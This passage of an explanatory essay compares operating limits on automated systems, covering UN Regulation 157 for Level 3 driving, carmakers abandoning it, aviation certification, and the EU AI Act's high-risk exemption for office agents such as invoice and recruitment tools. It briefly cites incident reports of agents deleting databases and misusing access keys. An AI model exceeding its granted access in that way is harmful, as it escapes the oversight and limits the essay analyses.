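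Germany, where BMW and Mercedes-Benz were developing such systems, proposed raising the speed limit to 130 km/h in September 2020, before the regulation was in force. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2020) records that most of the countries that spoke were fairly supportive, while Switzerland opposed the higher speed. Governments adopted the change in June 2022, and it entered into force on 4 January 2023, according to UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023).

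The increase from 60 to 130 km/h meant that a car would travel 361 metres, rather than 167, if its driver took ten seconds to put down a newspaper and take over. The car would also have 4.7 times as much kinetic energy in a crash.

The new version therefore added requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs, these included rules on lane changes, emergency vehicles, data collection and a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which brings the car to safety if the driver doesn't take over. Driving Vision News reports that the amendment drew on experience in various countries since 2020. That experience must have been short, and Germany had asked for the higher speed before there was any experience under the regulation. Even so, governments reconsidered the safety requirements when they raised the speed limit, whereas Boeing failed to do so when it extended MCAS.

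### What the market preferred

The restricted systems sold badly. BMW introduced its Level 3 option in March 2024 for 6,000 euros. It worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h, and drivers could do other things while it was on. According to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, BMW dropped it from the revised 7 Series in 2026, citing limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand. A buyer who spent 50 hours a year in suitable traffic jams and kept the car for five years would have paid 24 euros per hour of free time.

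Mercedes-Benz had a similar system that reached 95 km/h in Germany. *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* (Dnistran, January 2026) reports that Mercedes had temporarily scrapped it in the United States. S&P Global (2026) reports that Stellantis had shelved its own version in 2025 and that existing systems disappointed customers by switching off regularly. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) concludes that Level 3 is expensive and usable in only a few situations.

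Both German companies turned to more advanced Level 2 systems, which work in more places but require the driver to supervise them and remain responsible. When the narrow system proved unprofitable, the companies could sell a broader one under different rules instead of asking regulators to loosen the narrow system's limits further. An office could do the same by renaming its invoice agent an "assistant" and making a clerk responsible for whatever it does, even if she has no time to check its work.

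Engineering and cost must have held the companies back as well as regulation, since the legal speed limit for such systems had been 130 km/h for more than a year when BMW launched one that worked only up to 60 km/h. The retreat may also be temporary. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is working on a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph (about 130 km/h). BMW has made no such commitment. S&P Global reports that its head of research and development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that there was too little demand to make Level 3 profitable, but that BMW would pursue it if viable business models emerged. Still, these companies had an enforced restriction that apparently worked as intended, and they gave up the product because too few people would pay for it.

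### Who sets the limit and who pays

The cases differ most in who has to produce evidence before a limit changes.

| | Airliners | Level 2 driving in the United States | Level 3 driving under Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | The aviation authority, using the manufacturer's analysis | The manufacturer | Governments, in a shared regulation |
| Who must show that widening it is safe | The manufacturer, before approval | Nobody before the sale; the regulator has to find a defect afterwards | Governments when they change the rule, then the manufacturer for each system |
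| Who pays for accidents | Mainly the manufacturer, the airline and their insurers | Mainly the driver, unless a court also holds the manufacturer responsible | More of the responsibility can fall on the manufacturer while the system drives |

A manufacturer that has to prove a change is safe in advance can't go ahead just because nobody has shown it to be dangerous. This requirement stopped the reduction in crew size. Boeing had the same formal duty for MCAS, but it did much of the checking itself, and the FAA didn't know enough to question the result. Independent review therefore seems to matter as much as requiring the manufacturer to prove safety.

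Aviation regulators also have an unusually strong way to penalize companies. They can ground an aircraft without waiting for a court, which immediately stops the manufacturer's deliveries and the airlines' flights with it. The US grounding of the 737 MAX lasted 20 months. Tesla's recall, by contrast, changed its cars' software and left them on the road. But the prospect of a grounding didn't prevent the errors with MCAS, probably because the people who approved the system didn't expect the accidents. Knight Capital likewise didn't expect its order router to fail.

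### Where software agents differ

Speed, road type and angle of attack are physical quantities that sensors can measure, though sensors can also misread them. A car can therefore switch off its lane keeping above 130 km/h. No instrument measures whether an invoice is routine, so software must judge what is routine before it can apply a rule such as "routine invoices only", and the agent may get that judgement wrong.

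Unlike an autopilot dealing with ice or fog, an AI agent may also face people who try to deceive it. A fraudster who learns that an agent pays bills below 5,000 euros without approval will send bills for 4,900. A limit that has prevented accidents for years may therefore fail quickly against a person who studies it, so a good safety record is weaker evidence of future safety for an agent than for an autopilot.

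An aircraft type stays much the same for years, so each flight adds to what engineers know about it. The model behind an office agent may change several times a year, sometimes because the supplier replaces it. Under aviation's rules, each replacement would need a new assessment of every function it affects. Few companies could afford this for an invoice agent. Regulators could also be short of staff, since few aviation authorities would have enough people to assess the designs if thousands of companies each built their own aircraft.

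Agents also have an advantage over autopilots in aircraft and cars, because office work can usually wait. A car that stops on a motorway creates a new hazard, so Regulation 157 needs detailed rules for stopping. The invoice company can therefore set much more cautious limits than a carmaker can, and lose little more than some of the clerk's time.

Some of an office agent's operating conditions can be measured. Software can check that a payment is below a cap, that the bank account has been on file for six months and that the total matches a purchase order, and it can block the payment if any check fails. A restriction written in these terms would be closer to Regulation 157 than to a line in Tesla's manual, although a good forgery could still pass all three checks.

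## Laws that treat routine tasks differently

A legal limit on office work has to describe the permitted tasks in words, unlike the speed limit in UN Regulation 157, and somebody then has to decide whether a particular agent fits the description. For example, Article 6(3) of the European Union's AI Act exempts systems from the rules for *high-risk* AI if they play only a minor role in decisions in recruitment, lending, public benefits and other areas where a bad decision can seriously harm someone.

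The Act permits high-risk systems but requires their developers to assess and reduce the risks, make sure the systems perform accurately, and allow for human oversight. In the two-firm game, these requirements would add to the cost of extending an agent's job, so the exemption gives a company an equal incentive to keep the job narrow or to describe it as narrower than it is.

### How the exemption works

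Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and fewer on the *deployer*, which uses it. To classify a system, the provider starts with its *intended purpose*, the use described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The Act lists specific high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education and policing. Paying suppliers isn't one of them, so the invoice agent needs no exemption, however much money it handles.

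A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means evaluating personal aspects such as their reliability or performance at work. Otherwise, it is not high-risk if it meets any one of the four conditions in the European Commission's *Article 6*. The examples in the table come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

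| Condition | Example that qualifies | Example that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting deviations from earlier decisions | Checking past benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
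| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending whether to grant the claim |

These laws share the idea that an exempt system doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. This is a different test from whether a task is routine. Scoring 1,000 job applicants against the same criteria is repetitive and easy to specify in advance, but it is high-risk because the scores affect who gets an interview.

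Under the draft guidelines, a provider also can't make a high-risk system exempt simply by requiring human involvement, such as an approval step. This seems wise, because supervisors often accept what an automated system proposes.

The exemption does not depend on what a system has permission to do, however. A system that meets one of the conditions needs no assessment of whether it is dangerous in some other way. An agent that only sorts applications could therefore qualify even if its login also allows it to delete the personnel database. Other laws, such as those on data protection, may still apply, but Article 6(3) would do little about the deleted databases and misused access keys in the incident reports.

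### Who decides, and from when

The provider decides whether its own system qualifies. Before selling it or putting it into service, the provider must write down the intended purpose, why that purpose is on the high-risk list, which condition applies and why, and why the system doesn't profile people. It must also register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask for the written assessment.

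The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, kept the registration requirement but shortened the form. The old form, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, included a short summary of the provider's reasons and a list of the countries where the system was available. The amendments deleted both items. A rejected job applicant who looks up a system will be able to see which condition the provider relied on, but not the provider's reasoning.

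The amendments also postponed the main duties. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Commission published the proposal in November 2025 and the final version took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for most high-risk systems.

| What the rules cover | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with a listed use, including the exemption and its paperwork | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
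| AI in certain regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

The European Commission's *Article 49* places the registration duty in a part of the Act that the amendments didn't postpone. But the duty applies to systems that a provider has exempted under Article 6(3), which has no effect until December 2027, so the duty probably changes little before then.

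The amendments also treat routine functions differently when AI is part of a regulated product. Software used only for convenience, efficiency or automation no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The history of MCAS shows why that exception matters, although aircraft have their own certification rules.

The Commission's guidelines were due on 2 February 2026, but it published only a draft, on 19 May. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Even so, in July Secure Privacy (2026), which sells compliance software, called the draft the reference text for classification decisions.

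### An agent that sorts job applications

Suppose a retailer receives 1,000 applications for 20 jobs. At first, its agent only sorts the applications into folders by job and copies each applicant's qualifications into a searchable database. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, but this work is exempt. The draft guidelines include almost the same example, which they call a narrow procedural task while citing the clause on preparatory work. The work is exempt under either category, but this suggests that even the people who interpret the categories find them hard to tell apart.

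Next, the retailer has the agent flag incomplete applications, and it flags 150. The draft accepts a similar system for visa forms, as long as its purpose is to return the forms so that applicants can complete them. If the retailer returns the applications for completion, the agent probably remains exempt. But in a busy week the recruiters may never open the flagged applications, and then the flag has excluded 150 people. The draft treats any analysis that affects who reaches the next stage as filtering, which is a high-risk use, so the agent could lose its exemption without any change to the software.

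Finally, the agent ranks the applicants, which is clearly high-risk even if a recruiter can override the result. The ranking probably also counts as profiling, because the agent is judging how well people would do the job, and in that case none of the four conditions can exempt it. The sorting and flagging also lose their exemption if they feed into the ranking, because the European Commission would assess the linked steps as one system. Otherwise a provider could avoid the rules by splitting a high-risk agent into parts that each look harmless.

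Who would notice depends on how the ranking was added. If the supplier builds it as a new feature, it has to describe the feature and should reconsider the classification. If a recruiter types "put the best twenty at the top" into a general-purpose agent, nobody outside the company sees the instruction. Once the rules apply, a deployer that changes a system's purpose in this way can take on all the duties of a provider, and the recruiter may not know that this has happened.

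A national authority must examine an exempted system if it has "sufficient reason" to doubt the classification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80*. Someone has to bring that reason to light, such as an employee or a journalist. The applicant ranked 212th is unlikely to do so, because they get the same rejection as everyone else who was turned down.

Supervision is also divided. Under the amendments, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises agents whose provider also developed the underlying model, while national authorities supervise outside companies that use those agents. In the retailer's case, one authority might be responsible for the agent as sold and another for what the recruiter did with it.

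The invoice company could also end up with a high-risk agent. Suppose the agent already pays freelance translators, and the company lets it choose who gets the next job based on response times and past ratings. The draft gives a similar ranking of outside lawyers as an example of allocating work by personal behaviour, which is a high-risk use. A small addition to an accounts job could thus subject the agent to all the high-risk rules.

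### Loans, benefits and payments

In finance and public administration, whether the Act makes human oversight compulsory will depend on the kind of task. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is a high-risk use and requires oversight, but assessing a company's is not, even if the bank also checks the finances of an owner who guarantees the loan. A bank's agent could therefore assess a company for a loan of 20 million euros without meeting the high-risk rules, but would have to meet them to assess a person for a loan of 2,000 euros. This makes sense for a law meant to protect people's rights, but it shows that "high-risk" has little to do with the size of a possible loss.

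For public benefits, the exemption covers an agent that helps an official by looking up the relevant law and internal guidelines, but an agent that evaluates a person's eligibility is high-risk. A scheme like Robodebt might fall outside the Act altogether, because the Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, not fixed formulas. A rule limited to AI therefore leaves a considerable gap.

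Under the Canadian government's guide for its own staff, an agent's independence depends instead on the action it takes, such as spending money or updating a record. This would cover the invoice agent, which the EU's list omits. But an agent that only ranks applicants takes no action of this kind, so the EU's rule covers it better. The US Market Access Rule uses neither distinction and requires automatic limits on orders regardless of a trading program's purpose.

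### Can the boundary hold?

The obvious objection to Article 6(3) is that the company that saves money by claiming the exemption also decides whether it applies. Knight Capital assessed its own compliance with the Market Access Rule and wrongly concluded that it complied. A provider can make the same mistake in good faith, since the conditions use words such as "narrow" and "preparatory" that can be read too generously.

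The case for self-assessment is mainly practical. The draft exempts, for example, a recruitment tool that schedules interviews and one that acknowledges applications by email. Requiring the full high-risk procedure for these would be expensive and protect almost nobody. Checking each tool in advance would also take far more officials than are available, and some countries were late even in setting up their authorities. The written assessment at least gives an inspector something to compare with the product.

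Authorities can order a provider to correct a false classification, and the European Commission's *Article 80* provides for fines if the provider doesn't comply. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules. These fines are not much of a threat if inspectors rarely check classifications, and the shortened database entry gives outsiders less information for alerting inspectors to doubtful cases.

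On paper, the exemption is fairly tight. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the conditions narrowly, and the law firm McCann FitzGerald tells employers in its *Employment Spotlight* that the exemption offers "limited relief". The Commission can add or loosen conditions only with concrete and reliable evidence that the systems concerned pose no significant risk, and no change may lower the overall level of protection. This test is stricter than the one in the cyber agencies' May 2026 guidance for giving an agent more work.

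General-purpose agents fit the scheme less well, because classifying a system by its intended purpose assumes that it has a specific one. Under the draft, if a company presents its agent as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the sales material shows the agent choosing between candidates.

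This should discourage careless marketing, but it also encourages suppliers to exclude high-risk uses everywhere and leave their customers to deal with the consequences. The amendments strengthen that incentive: a supplier normally has to give technical help to a customer that becomes the new provider, unless the supplier clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The retailer whose recruiter typed one extra sentence could then have to give the authorities documents about a model it knows almost nothing about.

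The draft is also unclear about agents made of several parts. One paragraph could mean that the exemption never covers a component of an agentic system, while an earlier paragraph removes the exemption only when the linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The earlier paragraph's rule makes more sense, since the other would make an interview scheduler high-risk just because it was part of an agent. But a provider can't be sure that an inspector will agree.

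Even a correct classification may go out of date. High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates are mostly exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly, which gives providers a reason to launch early. Much will depend on whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change. An agent can also gain new abilities without its stated purpose changing.

The law faces the same kind of pressure as task restrictions, and its limits can be postponed before they apply. According to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, more than 110 EU-based businesses were among those asking for a two-year pause in enforcement. Lawmakers delayed the rules for listed uses by 16 months, partly because of cost and partly because the technical standards and several national authorities weren't ready. They kept both the exemption's conditions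 and the register.

There has been almost no enforcement so far, because the high-risk duties start in December 2027 and authorities can't penalise providers for ignoring them before then. Nobody knows yet how often authorities will challenge an exemption or how courts will interpret a "narrow procedural task". The first useful evidence will probably come in 2028 at the earliest, from cases in which an inspector compares a provider's written assessment with what its agent does.
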